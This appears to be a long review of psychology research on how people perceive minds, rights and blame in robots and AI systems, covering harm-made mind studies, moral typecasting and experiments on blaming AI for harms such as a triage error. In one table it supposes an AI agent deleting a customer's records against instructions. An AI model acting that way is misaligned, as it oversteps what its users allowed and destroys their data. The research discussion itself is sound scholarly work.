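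Support for robot rights depends heavily on the right. De Graaf and colleagues found that people were more willing to grant robots rights to energy and updates than rights to vote or own property. An owner would want to charge and update a robot anyway, so people can support these rights without concern for its welfare. Companies also have legal rights, such as the right to enter into contracts, that protect human interests. Conversely, someone may pity a robot and still oppose legal protection for it. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* reports that political differences in moral concern extended only partly to views on legal protection.

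People give up nothing when they express moral concern for an AI in a survey. Ladak and colleagues caution that behaviour may not match their results, citing the privacy paradox, in which people say they value privacy but don't act accordingly online. In the experiment by Nijssen and colleagues, sparing the robot meant harm to imaginary strangers, but participants themselves gave up nothing.

There is some evidence on whether people will make small but real sacrifices for machines. IO+'s *A 'sweet' robot?* reports that children in Nijssen's experiments were more willing to share their stickers with a robot if they thought it behaved like a human, whatever it looked like. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people offered more money in economic exchanges to systems that expressed emotions. But a generous offer can also be a tactic if the other side can reject it. A dictator game removes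 that motive, because one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Even then, participants would have to believe that the money did something for the machine.

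## How harming or helping a machine makes it seem to have a mind

How others treat something may also lead people to think it can feel. To test this, researchers tell participants about someone harming or helping a robot, then ask them how much of a mind the robot has.

Psychologists call the proposed mechanism dyadic completion. The idea is that people think a wrong needs both a wrongdoer and a victim, so someone who reads about deliberate cruelty looks for a victim who can feel. If the only candidate is a robot, the reader attributes pain to it. By the same logic, an accident should have less effect than an attack, and a kind act should make its recipient seem more capable of pleasure.

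### A starved patient, a stabbed robot and a corpse

*The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) reports four experiments in which people attributed more mind to a patient in a vegetative state, a robot or a corpse after reading that someone had harmed the victim on purpose. In one story, a nurse deliberately unplugs the patient's food supply, while in the comparison version she does her job (Association for Psychological Science, *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*). In another, the robot's caretaker either re-oils its circuits or, out of envy of its creator, stabs its sensors with a scalpel. In the third, a mortician violates a corpse (Live Science, *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind*).

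Readers of the harmful versions thought the victims were more capable of pain, and also attributed more agency and experience to them in general. As the mechanism predicts, unintentional harm did not have the same effect. The rise in agency is harder to explain, because a victim only needs to be able to feel, not plan. Perhaps people who think a robot can feel pain infer that it has other capacities too, as they did with the assistant Corion.

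In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Marieke Wieringa and colleagues repeated the robot experiment with 429 people, and then with 677. The original story described the robot as able to detect and show emotions, which might have exaggerated the effect, so half the participants read that it had no such abilities. The table shows average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the robot can feel pain.

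| Robot | Experiment 1, treated well | Experiment 1, harmed | Experiment 2, treated well | Experiment 2, harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects and shows emotions | 2.61 | 2.95 | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| Has no emotional abilities | 1.84 | 2.09 | 1.34 | 1.57 |

Harm raised perceived pain by about 0.3 points in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second. Both effects were statistically significant but much smaller than the original ones, and neither clearly depended on the robot's emotional abilities. Readers rated even the harmed robots well below the midpoint of 4, so most still denied that the robot could feel pain.

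They still condemned the attack, rating stabbing the robot 2.33 on average and oiling it 5.14 on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). People can evidently judge an act wrong without believing that its target suffers. In the first experiment, however, readers could also see the robot's creator as a victim, because Dr. Richardson was ruining the creator's work. In the second, Dr. Richardson is himself the creator and harms the robot because he is bored with maintaining it. Perceived pain rose slightly more in this version, as it should if readers need a victim, but the difference between the experiments could easily be due to chance.

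The replications did not reproduce the general increase in perceived mind. Overall mind ratings were nearly the same whether Dr. Richardson harmed the robot or looked after it. With perceived pain held constant, harm appeared to lower perceived experience by about 0.2 points. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that readers may have denied the robot's mind to justify the harm or to make the robot less unsettling.

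A negative figure like this would appear even if nobody dehumanized the robot. People who give a robot a high rating for pain tend to rate its other feelings highly too. Suppose the story of the stabbing raises only the pain rating, by one point. A reader who rates the stabbed robot's pain at 3 would then have rated the well-treated robot's pain at 2. That reader tends to give lower ratings than someone who rates the well-treated robot's pain at 3, and so will usually see less experience in the robot. An analysis that holds pain constant compares these two readers. It is safer to conclude that harm slightly raised ratings of pain and had little effect on ratings of other feelings.

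### Conscious victims

A fifth experiment by Ward and colleagues found the reverse for conscious victims, with people attributing less mind to them when someone harmed them. This fits research on dehumanization, in which people deny victims some of their humanity, often making the harm easier to justify. On this account, people attribute more mind to a harmed robot because the scene otherwise lacks a victim. A conscious person already counts as a victim, so people have no need to add mind and can instead attribute less.

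The limits of the rating scale might explain the reversal more simply, but they don't explain the replications well. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, point out that ratings of a corpse or robot may start near the bottom of the scale and those of a conscious person near the top. If a disturbing story merely made people answer more erratically, the low ratings would rise and the high ones would fall. In the replications, however, ratings of the robot's other feelings also started low and did not rise with its pain rating.

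### A burned face

In *Avatars in Pain*, Swiderska and Küster (2018) compared images of robotic and human-like avatars with and without a facial wound, and asked people about the avatars' agency and experience. People attributed more mind to the wounded avatars. Perceived pain and empathy both helped explain the increase.

In their 2020 study, the same researchers varied injury and intention separately. Each of the 253 participants saw one picture of a human or robotic avatar, with or without a burn on its face. In the picture, a hand either pointed a taser at the avatar or offered it a flower. Participants then rated the avatar's mind on nine items about feelings, personality and consciousness, so the study measured perceived experience but not agency.

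| Avatar | Experience without burn, 1 to 7 | Experience with burn, 1 to 7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, offered a flower | 4.05 | 5.37 | 1.32 |
| Human, threatened with a taser | 4.19 | 4.42 | 0.23 |
| Robot, offered a flower | 2.26 | 2.42 | 0.16 |
| Robot, threatened with a taser | 2.00 | 2.28 | 0.28 |

The burn significantly raised perceived experience overall, but most of the increase came from the human avatar with the flower. For the robots, the average increase was 0.22 points, about one standard error if the groups were equal in size. The burn's effect did not differ reliably between robots and humans, but the study is weak evidence that a wound makes a robot in particular seem to feel more. Participants did not attribute less mind to the human avatars when they were injured, although Ward and colleagues' fifth experiment suggested that they would. Perhaps people do not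 see an avatar as a fully conscious person, since even the unharmed ones averaged only about 4.

The taser and the flower did not differ significantly in their effect on perceived experience, even though nearly everyone in a follow-up sample of 28 read the taser as hostile and the flower as kind. This is a problem for the view that malice makes people see a mind in the victim, but less so for dyadic completion, which allows kindness to have the same effect. Every picture included the hand, so the comparison can't show whether both gestures raised perceived experience equally or neither raised it. The burn's effect also has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve morality, since damaged skin suggests a body that can hurt.

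### Repairing a household robot

Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested the prediction about helping on 129 people in Japan, mostly of student age and recruited through acquaintances of the research team. Participants imagined finding a relative's household robot, HK-12, waving its arms uselessly. In the version each participant read, either the participant or the relative then either repaired the robot with a screwdriver or just moved it to the next room.

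Participants who imagined repairing HK-12 themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it. This effect did not appear when the relative did the repair. The result for experience as a whole followed the same pattern but was not statistically significant (p = .075 for the difference between helping and watching), and the paper reports no test of agency. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that people know their own kind intentions better than somebody else's, and so more readily see the machine as someone to be kind to.

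The comparison is not entirely fair, because the repaired robot works and the one in the next room is still broken. A working robot might seem more capable of everything, including pleasure, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the relative's repair also left HK-12 working and had no effect. The wording may also have contributed to the effect, since participants read that they "worried about" the robot they repaired.

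People who imagined making the repair also granted HK-12 more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away. That reluctance may not depend on seeing a mind in HK-12, since people are presumably also reluctant to throw away a washing machine they have just fixed. Reluctance to hit HK-12 with a bat did not change, probably because it was already near the top of the scale in every group.

### A robot made of gelatin

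Eating a robot is a more drastic way to treat it. In *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026) built a small swaying figure out of gelatin, sugar and apple juice, with thin arms and eyes drawn in edible ink. They showed 1,094 Japanese adults two videos of it. In one, it gave a person advice in a low male voice. In the other, it made baby-like noises and seemed delighted by a waving hand and frightened by an inflating toy.

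Participants rated the adviser higher on agency and the baby-like figure higher on experience. They were slightly more reluctant to eat the adviser, the opposite of what we would expect if reluctance to eat something increases with its perceived experience. However, median reluctance was 5 out of 7 for both, and the guilt participants expected to feel did not differ significantly between the two.

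Shimoyama and colleagues report no significant relationship between perceived mind and either reluctance or guilt, but they describe testing only whether agency and experience correlated differently with these answers. The correlations ranged from .09 to .19. With more than a thousand participants, even the smallest would be distinguishable from zero, so the data show a weak link. Disgust or unfamiliarity may have mattered more, and nobody in this experiment ate anything. They mention an earlier study by Nakata and colleagues, in which a moving edible robot could make people feel guilty about eating it.

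The experiment changed the robot's behaviour, not how anyone treated it, so it doesn't test whether harming a robot makes it seem to have a mind. An edible robot would suit such a test because researchers could ask people about its mind before and after they ate it. Research on meat suggests that people might see less mind in the robot afterwards. Shimoyama and colleagues cite a finding that people rated the moral status of cows lower after eating beef jerky. Unlike readers of a story about Dr. Richardson, people who eat something have a reason to play down its feelings. A user who abuses a chatbot might similarly come to see less mind in it while a bystander sees more, but none of these experiments tested that.

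### Which comes first

Perceived experience and moral concern are correlated, and the influence could run in either direction or both. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021) notes findings in both directions. People are more verbally aggressive towards a robot when they attribute less mind to it, and seeing a robot suffer may also prompt them to infer that it has a mind.

Experiments support both directions to some extent. *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) found that changing people's explicit views of a robot's mind changed how acceptable they found abuse of it. In the other direction, Wieringa and colleagues had participants read stories about a robot, which moved judgments of right and wrong by 2.8 and 2.4 points but perceived pain by only 0.3 and 0.4, roughly a tenth to a sixth as much.

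These figures can't show how much of the correlation between moral concern and perceived experience in surveys comes from concern affecting perception, and how much from the reverse. A story changes the reader's view of one act, whereas survey respondents may have cared about animals, or felt contempt for machines, for years before being asked what a dog or a robot can feel. Such long-held attitudes could affect perceived experience much more than a short story does. If they do, the correlation overstates how much moral concern would grow if people became convinced that an AI system could feel.

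Tanibe and colleagues found that perceived pleasure statistically accounted for the link between helping HK-12 and granting it rights. But, as with Gray and Wegner's mediation test, the order could be reversed, with granting rights leading people to perceive pleasure. Telling the two orders apart requires experiments that change only perceived pleasure or only the granting of rights, or repeated measurements that show which changes first.

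### After the story

It is unclear whether any of these effects last. In the experiments with Dr. Richardson, HK-12 and the burned avatars, participants answered questions in the same session, and the researchers did not report asking them again later. Tanibe and colleagues caution that answers about an imaginary robot may not match how people would behave towards a real one.

Reactions to real robots are suggestive but hard to interpret. After someone beheaded the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT in Philadelphia in 2015, many people expressed sympathy for it on social media. Küster and Swiderska doubt that the story would have attracted so much attention if people hadn't already had a reason to care about the robot. Researchers could follow up with readers a week or a month after a harm story to test whether they still see more capacity for pain in that robot, and whether they also see more in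 other robots.

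## Moral typecasting: agents and victims as opposed roles

In the experiments on harmed robots, researchers expected people who saw a wrongdoer to look for a victim. Moral typecasting adds that people who see someone as doing good or evil find it harder to see that same person as able to suffer. If this also applies to machines, an AI system that people hold responsible for harm would also lose their sympathy.

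### Two minds in every wrong

In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people judge right and wrong using a template of two minds, an agent who intends something and a patient who suffers from it. The template is like the usual picture of a dog as furry, four-legged and barking, which people use even though some dogs are hairless or never bark. It depends on what people perceive, so a wrong can fit it even if nobody was really hurt.

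Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, had already made two predictions based on the roles of agent and victim. Someone who sees a person in one role should see less of the other role's qualities in that person, and more of those qualities in anyone next to that person. The predictions apply to good deeds as well as bad ones, so heroes and villains should both seem less sensitive to pain, and people should blame victims less for bad acts and praise them less for good ones.

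A single act of theft needs a thief and a victim, and someone who takes money out of their own wallet has stolen nothing. A thief can still be robbed the next day, but moral typecasting further claims that observers keep seeing a person in the same role from one act to the next.

### Independent dimensions or a trade-off

If agency and experience are independent, people can rate an entity high on both, as they rated ordinary adults in the 2007 survey. Typecasting predicts that seeing more moral agency in an entity lowers its perceived patiency.

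Gray and Wegner reply that the right angle between experience and agency in the 2007 data shows only that people can separate the two. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces one that contrasts experience with agency, so the data are compatible with typecasting. But they don't support it, because characters who seemed more capable of planning also seemed more capable of pain.

A simple model shows how both could be true. Suppose perceived patiency is *P* = *M* − *tA*, where *M* is how much mind people see in an entity overall, *A* is its perceived moral agency and *t* is the strength of typecasting. With *t* = 0.3, an adult with *M* = 9 and *A* = 8 has a patiency of 6.6, while a vacuum cleaner with *M* = 1 and *A* = 1 has 0.7. The adult has more agency and more patiency, even though each point of agency lowers patiency by 0.3. To detect typecasting, researchers have to compare entities that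 seem to have about the same amount of mind.

| Entity | If the dimensions are independent | If people typecast |
|---|---|---|
| A rescuer who runs into a burning house | much praise, and burns hurt as much as they would hurt anyone | much praise, but burns hurt less than they would hurt a bystander |
| An infant | little blame, and pain matters a great deal | the same |
| An AI agent that deletes a customer's records against instructions | more blame, with no change in its capacity to suffer | more blame, and even less capacity to suffer |

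The rescuer is the clearest test of the three. Both accounts make the same prediction about the infant. They make different predictions about the AI agent, but people already rate ChatGPT's capacity to feel about as low as a rock's, so the rating can hardly fall further.

### Blame and broken glass

Gray and Wegner first compared people who differ in obvious ways, such as age. In one study, 69 participants read that Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Sam and Roger were each either 5 or 25 years old. Participants thought the young Sam was less responsible than the adult Sam, and that the young Roger felt more pain than the adult Roger.

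In another study, 60 people read about Chris, an ordinary man, or Matthew, a man with the mental functioning of an eight-year-old. Each killed, stole, defused a bomb and rescued hostages on someone else's orders. On 7-point scales, moral agency averaged 5.54 for Chris and 4.25 for Matthew, while capacity for pain and pleasure averaged 4.28 for Chris and 5.83 for Matthew. Chris's 4.28 is strangely low, since it suggests that participants were close to neutral about whether an ordinary man can feel pain. They may have been rating something else, such as how easily he is hurt.

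Neither study is strong evidence for typecasting. Most people believe that children are less responsible than adults and more easily hurt, and they can hold both beliefs without one causing the other.

A third study tested whether the pattern extends to people with exceptional moral agency. Thirty-eight participants imagined 14 people stepping on broken glass, including Mother Teresa, Hitler, an orphan and a network administrator. Participants expected people who deserved more blame or praise to feel less pain. The correlation across the 14 was −.67, with a 95% interval of about −.89 to −.22 by the Fisher method. It was almost the same without the villains (−.64) or without the heroes (−.66). However, people may think of both dictators and nuns who work in slums as unusually tough, which could also explain the correlation.

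### Two men who differ in one respect

The better-controlled experiments compared two similar men, Michael and Jeffrey. Participants answered on a scale from "definitely Michael" to "definitely Jeffrey", with "can't decide" in the middle, so an average could be at most three points from the middle.

| What set one man apart | People | Question | Average lean towards the answer typecasting predicts |
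|---|---|---|---|
| He was more sensitive to pain | 78 | Who is more responsible for the car they stole together? | 0.41 |
| He led a walkout in defence of green policies | 50 | Who feels more pain from spilled coffee? | 0.84 |
| He took the lead in introducing polluting policies | 42 | Who feels more pain from spilled coffee? | 0.36 |
| He got the other to leave a restaurant without paying | 103, with the next row | Who feels more pain from scraped hands? | 0.53 |
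| He got the other to book certain flights | see above | Who feels more pain from scraped hands? | −0.09, not significant |

The last two rows show that participants thought the man who took the lead acted about equally intentionally in both stories, but taking the lead made him seem less sensitive to pain only when the act was wrong. Gray and Wegner conclude that moral agency reduces perceived patiency, while general agency, such as being influential or determined, does not.

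For a sharper contrast, they compared a software company's CEO with a nursing-home worker who is secretly a psychopath. Participants thought the CEO was more powerful, determined and dominant, and the psychopath more capable of evil. They also thought a murderer on the loose was more likely to kill the CEO. But that question measures vulnerability rather than feeling, and a man who enjoys hurting people may simply seem harder to kill.

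The effects in the table are small, and they may depend on comparing two men. Gray and Wegner report that some of the effects were harder to detect in pretests without a direct comparison. Researchers who ask about one AI system at a time could therefore miss typecasting even if it occurs.

### Earlier roles and pain pills

Gray and Wegner tested whether a moral role carries over to new situations by having 101 people read that Jeffrey hid cocaine in Michael's desk to get him fired. They report that participants then blamed Michael less than Jeffrey for a later, unrelated misdeed, and thought Michael would feel more pain from a fall. The published averages show this only if the scale ran opposite to the direction described. Palo Alto University's *Moral Typecasting May Play A Large Role in How People Perceive Offenders* describes later research by Andrea Miller and Eugene Borgida, which also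 found that offenders' and victims' roles in earlier simulated crimes influenced how participants saw them.

The prediction about people nearby also received some support. Participants read about David, a science teacher who is sharing a train compartment with either an orphan or a decorated Red Cross pilot when terrorists attack. On 4-point scales, they rated David as more responsible for the passengers' revolt when he was with the orphan (2.46) than when he was with the pilot (2.07), and as less sensitive to pain (1.54 compared with 2.07). This could be an ordinary contrast effect, since almost any adult seems tough next to a frightened child.

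In one study, 82 people were shown 21 pairs of individuals and divided three tablets between the two in each pair. For half the participants the tablets caused brief pain, and for the other half brief pleasure. The serial killer Ted Bundy received the most pain, followed by Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama, then a teacher and a radiology technician, and finally an orphan and a rape victim. The order for pleasure was the reverse. One participant reasoned that the Dalai Lama could bear the pain after everything he had achieved. It is hard to explain why he and Mother Teresa received more pain than a teacher by a wish to see people get what they deserve. But the instructions had reminded participants that some people are more sensitive than others, which may have led them to think about toughness.

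### Whether the experiments show typecasting

*Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (Arico, 2012) argues that these data don't show that the two roles exclude each other, or that seeing someone in one role makes people see them less in the other. Arico attributes the differences to confounding features of the characters. His explanation is convincing for the pilot and the orphan, who differ in age, training and courage as well as moral role. It is less convincing for Michael and Jeffrey, though someone who leads a walkout or leaves without paying may also seem bolder, and so less bothered by hot coffee. The story about booking flights only partly rules out this possibility, because booking flights doesn't require boldness.

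Even if the experiments are sound, they show a weaker effect than the theory describes. A half-point lean means people think a wrongdoer feels somewhat less pain, but they can still see him as a victim.

FORRT's *Moral typecasting* lists one replication, from the 2018 project Many Labs 2, which repeated the study of Sam and Roger. The difference in perceived responsibility between the adult and the child was 0.95 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 in the original study. The original finding is therefore solid, but it is also the finding that common sense best explains. In *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, Xiao calls the original studies underpowered and proposes to repeat them with better measures and with groups as well as individuals.

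*Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016) raises a different problem, because across its six studies, including one about a corporation, people attributed less agency to harmful agents than to neutral or kind ones. In the first study, 60 Americans read about John, who either mugs people, works in retail or gives food and shelter to those in need, and then rated him on the seven agency capacities from 2007. Harmful agents seem to get lower ratings mainly because people infer from the harm that the agent lacks qualities such as reason or self-control.

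A defender of typecasting could point out that John may be poor at planning and still be highly blameworthy, just as the psychopath seemed less determined than the CEO but more capable of evil. This defence works for the 2009 experiments, which measured blame, praise and intention, but not for Gray, Young and Waytz's later claim that people automatically infer a capacity for agency in anyone they see as a moral agent. If Khamitov and colleagues are right, doing harm can increase blame while lowering perceived agency.

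### Wrongs without a victim

Critics also doubt that every wrong involves a victim. Arico thinks defining morality in terms of agent and patient is far too narrow. Another objection, in a post published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, is that the theory reduces many moral ideas to harm. In a well-known example, people condemn sex between siblings even after hearing that both enjoyed it and used protection.

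Gray, Young and Waytz suggest that people may still sense harm in the siblings' case after hearing that there was none, just as a visitor on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon can know that the glass is safe and still be afraid of falling. In a study they describe, people who considered flag burning more immoral also rated unrelated injuries, such as a stubbed toe, as more painful, but they did not rate unpleasant foods as more disgusting. When about 100 people each named an immoral act, 51% named murder, rape or some other direct harm.

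This evidence suggests that harm is central to how people think about morality, but not that every judgment starts from it. People may decide that an act is wrong and then look for a victim to justify that view. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* acknowledges this possibility but argues that harm is the basis of the judgment. The theory is also hard to refute if emotional and spiritual damage count as suffering. In *Cubist Consequentialism*, Bauman, Wisneski and Skitka (2012) make the more modest claim that the template is useful for organising processes often involved in moral judgment.

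For AI, this dispute matters less than the one about the experiments. When an AI system deletes someone's records or injures a pedestrian, the victim is obvious, so the template could apply even if it doesn't fit every wrong.

### What typecasting predicts for AI

The targets in the 2009 experiments were all human. If the theory extends to AI, people who blame a system for a wrong should feel less sympathy for it and think it less able to suffer. People who see a system as a victim should blame it less. Praise should have the same effect as blame, so a robot that rescues a swimmer should also seem less sensitive to damage.

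Becoming more capable should not have these effects by itself. An AI agent that books flights well has more general agency, but booking flights made no difference to Jeffrey's perceived pain. The prediction that more agency brings more blame and less sympathy therefore applies only to moral agency.

Measurements of AI systems give little support to a trade-off between moral agency and moral patiency. In Ladak and colleagues' ratings of 26 entities, the robot puppy had the highest moral patiency of the AI systems and much less moral agency than the self-driving car, as typecasting would predict. But the robot vacuum cleaner scored lowest of the AI systems on both. As the model above shows, comparing such different machines can't settle the question. Describing the assistant Corion as autonomous made AI seem both more threatening and more deserving of good treatment, but autonomy is a form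 of general agency, not specifically moral agency, so this result doesn't directly test typecasting.

The conjoint experiment comes closer to a test, because it varied moral agency separately from the AIs' other features. Participants were more likely to say that harming an AI was the greater wrong if that AI acted on moral judgments. In the pill study, by contrast, participants assigned more pain to people with a record of good deeds. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can think it very wrong to hurt a saint and still expect the saint to bear pain well. But if sympathy means unwillingness to harm, moral agency increased sympathy for these AIs.

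These studies of AI were not designed to test typecasting, and they don't compare how much a system seems to suffer after it has done right, wrong or neither. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* cites the 2009 paper for the view that people see entities that can experience the world as moral patients, but that view could be true without any trade-off between being seen as an agent and being seen as a victim. On this evidence, the idea that people typecast AI is an assumption carried over from how they judge other people.

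Researchers could test typecasting directly by describing the same robot dog as saving a child, attacking one or skilfully fetching a ball, and then asking people how much it could suffer and how wrong it would be to harm it. A robot dog is a better choice than ChatGPT because its ratings for feeling start higher, so a drop would be easier to detect. The rescue is the most useful version because typecasting predicts that it, too, will make the dog seem less able to suffer. If people just think less of harmful agents, only the attack should lower the ratings.

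## How people blame AI systems for harm

Moral typecasting concerns how people see an agent they already hold responsible. Before blaming anyone, people usually judge whether harm occurred, whether the suspect caused it, what the suspect knew or intended, and whether they could have acted otherwise. When the suspect is an AI system, people also have to decide how much blame belongs to those who built or used it.

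A story from *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) can illustrate each of these judgments. A woman named Taylor goes to the emergency room at West Medical after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, common symptoms of a heart attack. The hospital's AI system classifies her as non-critical. She waits eight hours, has a heart attack and dies without proper care.

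Some of the 406 people in the study read this version, while others read that a doctor examined Taylor after the wait and prescribed medication. In a second study, 538 people read similar stories, some about an African American patient or about kidney failure. Everyone rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and the hospital deserved.

### Harm and cause

The patient's death increased blame for all three, but most for the hospital. The researchers also varied whether the AI gave no reason, cited the patient's lack of pre-existing conditions, or gave a discriminatory reason, such as Taylor being a woman. The table shows how much of the variation in blame each factor explains (partial eta squared).

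| Who received the blame | Patient's death, first study | Patient's death, second study | AI's explanation, first study | AI's explanation, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | .02 | .04 | .02 | .00 |
| Developer | .02 | .03 | .06 | .07 |
| Hospital | .07 | .08 | .02 | .01 |

The discriminatory reason mainly increased blame for the developer. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. A developer can decide what explanations the system gives, and a hospital can decide whether to rely on the system.

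The AI's classification and the eight-hour wait both helped cause Taylor's death, but something can cause harm without being guilty of it. A driver can say that worn brakes were to blame for a crash without thinking that the brakes did anything wrong. Lima and colleagues left "blame" undefined because they wanted people's ordinary intuitions. A participant who gave the AI a 4 may therefore have meant only that its mistake led to the death.

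Still, people seem to consider more than causation when they assign blame. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit for a task than a non-autonomous one, even when its autonomy had not directly contributed to the result.

### What the system knew

Perceived agency matters most when people ask what the AI knew and intended. In *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019) predict that people will hold a robot more responsible the more they think it understands the situation, acts intentionally and has free will. They also expect people to hold a robot more responsible if it looks more human or can do more harm. The paper presents no new data, but later experiments are relevant to several of its predictions.

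Bigman and colleagues use "intentionality" to mean believing that an action will have a certain outcome, whether or not one wants it. Taylor's AI could therefore act intentionally even if nobody thinks it has desires. But if it judged her healthy, it made a mistake. If it had calculated a high risk of a heart attack and still sent her to the waiting room, it would have been reckless, because it took a risk it knew about.

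Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested how much such knowledge matters. They had 513 Americans read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Then either a dry season left many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered.

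Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame (a partial eta squared of .22, compared with .04 for the type of agent). It also made the action seem more wrong, by about the same amount for the human, the company and the robot. Participants did not think any of the three wanted to pollute the groundwater.

Stuart and Kneer also checked whether participants meant "knew" literally by offering more cautious wordings, such as "had information" and "knew" in quotation marks. Participants did not prefer these for the robot any more than for the human. This evidence is limited because half the participants had just read that Jarvis knew about the pollution, so agreeing that he knew shows that they understood the story. The effect on blame is more informative, since the story did not specify how much blame a robot that knew would deserve.

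### Whether a worse outcome means less blame

Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that after real harm, people look for a human who is truly responsible, and so excuse the robot. They also suggest that people use blame to teach, so they correct a robot after a near miss but would rather correct the human behind it once someone has suffered.

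The effect is uncertain. Only about 43 people read each version of the story, and the drop in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it did not (p = .078). Lima and colleagues found the opposite in both of their larger hospital studies, where participants blamed the AI more if the patient died. Those participants could also blame a developer and a hospital, so if looking for humans to blame reduced the blame on the AI, it should have done so there too.

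These results also raise doubts about Bigman and colleagues' 2019 prediction that people would respond to harm by looking for an intentional agent, which would make a harmful robot seem more capable of intention and therefore more responsible. This is the dyadic completion tested with harmed robots, applied to the agent rather than the victim. But in Stuart and Kneer's experiment, harm did not lead people to attribute more knowledge or desire to the robot, and may have slightly reduced the knowledge they attributed to it.

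*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports a similar separation in seven experiments. When stories described a robot in mental terms, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but they did not rate its actions as more intentional when the consequences were bad.

### Whether it could have acted otherwise

People may agree that an AI made a fatal mistake and still excuse it because it was only following its programming. Bigman and colleagues expect this excuse to weaken as AI systems become harder to understand, since unpredictable behaviour looks more like free will. Lima and colleagues found that an AI's explanation of its decision did not by itself change how much blame anyone received. This is only indirect evidence against the prediction, because a short explanation may not make a system seem more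 predictable.

The researchers also tried to change perceived autonomy by telling some participants that the AI had learned which patients to prioritize without explicit rules from its developer. This barely affected how much control people thought the developer had, so the experiment could not show whether autonomy matters. The result suggests that one sentence about machine learning won't change many people's view of what a program can do.

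Lima and colleagues sorted the reasons that 993 people gave for blaming or excusing the AI in the two hospital studies and an earlier study about hiring. The table shows how much more or less blame people gave when their reasons included a particular idea, with the other ideas and the details of the story held constant. Differences smaller than 0.3 points were not statistically significant.

| Idea in the participant's reason | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer | Blame for the user |
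|---|---|---|---|
| The AI made the decision or is to blame | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04 |
| Machines cannot be blamed | −1.36 | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| The AI follows its programming, or people developed it | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| People should oversee the AI, or its user is responsible | +0.10 | −0.36 | +0.45 |

The details of the story alone explained 3% of the variation in blame for the AI, and adding these reasons raised that to about 44%. Lima and colleagues conclude that blame for an AI depends mainly on whether people think machines can be blamed at all. That is plausible but partly circular, because someone who writes that software can't be blamed is largely repeating the low rating they have just given.

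The results may also mean that people don't work through the steps in order. Lima and colleagues describe a philosophical view on which people react to a wrongdoer first and consider its sentience or autonomy later, if at all. Someone angry about Taylor's death might blame the AI immediately, then remember that it is a program and blame it less. A questionnaire filled in afterwards would record only the later judgment.

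### When AI receives more blame than a human

According to Lima and colleagues, most research finds that people blame AI more than simpler machines, such as vending machines, but less than humans. Moral dilemmas are the best-known exception.

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues compared humans and robots in a trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of four. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that participants expected the robot to pull the lever more than they expected a human to, and judged a human less severely than the robot for not pulling it. Malle's group later found that people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting. This difference disappeared when the robot looked humanoid, so people may judge a robot by human standards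 once it looks human enough.

Stuart and Kneer quote a later suggestion by Malle and colleagues that people do not grant robots the same justifications as humans. A person who doesn't pull a lever to sacrifice one person and save others can explain that they could not bring themselves to kill someone. A robot that people think has no feelings can't plausibly offer this excuse. People could therefore blame a robot more because they think it lacks feelings, at least when it refuses to make such a sacrifice.

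However, people don't always want robots to save the most people. *Innocence over utilitarianism* notes that people expect this specifically when the robot must choose between acting for the greater good and doing nothing. In the paper's experiments, the robot had to rescue someone either way, and participants judged it more positively for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who were to blame for the accident.

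Taylor's case is different because nobody benefited from the AI's mistake. The dilemma studies would apply if the hospital had one free bed and the AI had to choose between her and several other patients. They provide little evidence about blame for an ordinary error, where a human and a machine have both failed to do what everyone wanted.

The difference in how people blame humans and machines may be small for errors and other broken rules. In the first two studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), people blamed agents more for violating a norm than for following it, and the increase was about the same for humans and machines. Lima and colleagues cite an experiment in which people blamed AI and human decision-makers similarly for bail decisions, although they had assigned less responsibility to the AI beforehand.

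The same pattern appeared in their own studies, where participants rated both blame and how responsible each party was for making sure the decision was correct. In the first hospital study, the AI's average responsibility rating was 3.26, compared with 4.40 for the developer and 4.71 for the hospital. So people can blame an AI for a bad decision while expecting humans to prevent it.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* also cites an analysis of more than 80 experiments, which concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. The trolley results fit this conclusion, but Stuart and Kneer's do not. In their experiment, knowing about the pollution greatly affected judgments of the robot as well as the human, and a bad outcome did not increase blame for the robot. The difference in how people judge machines and humans probably doesn't hold for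 every kind of harm.

### Why discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage

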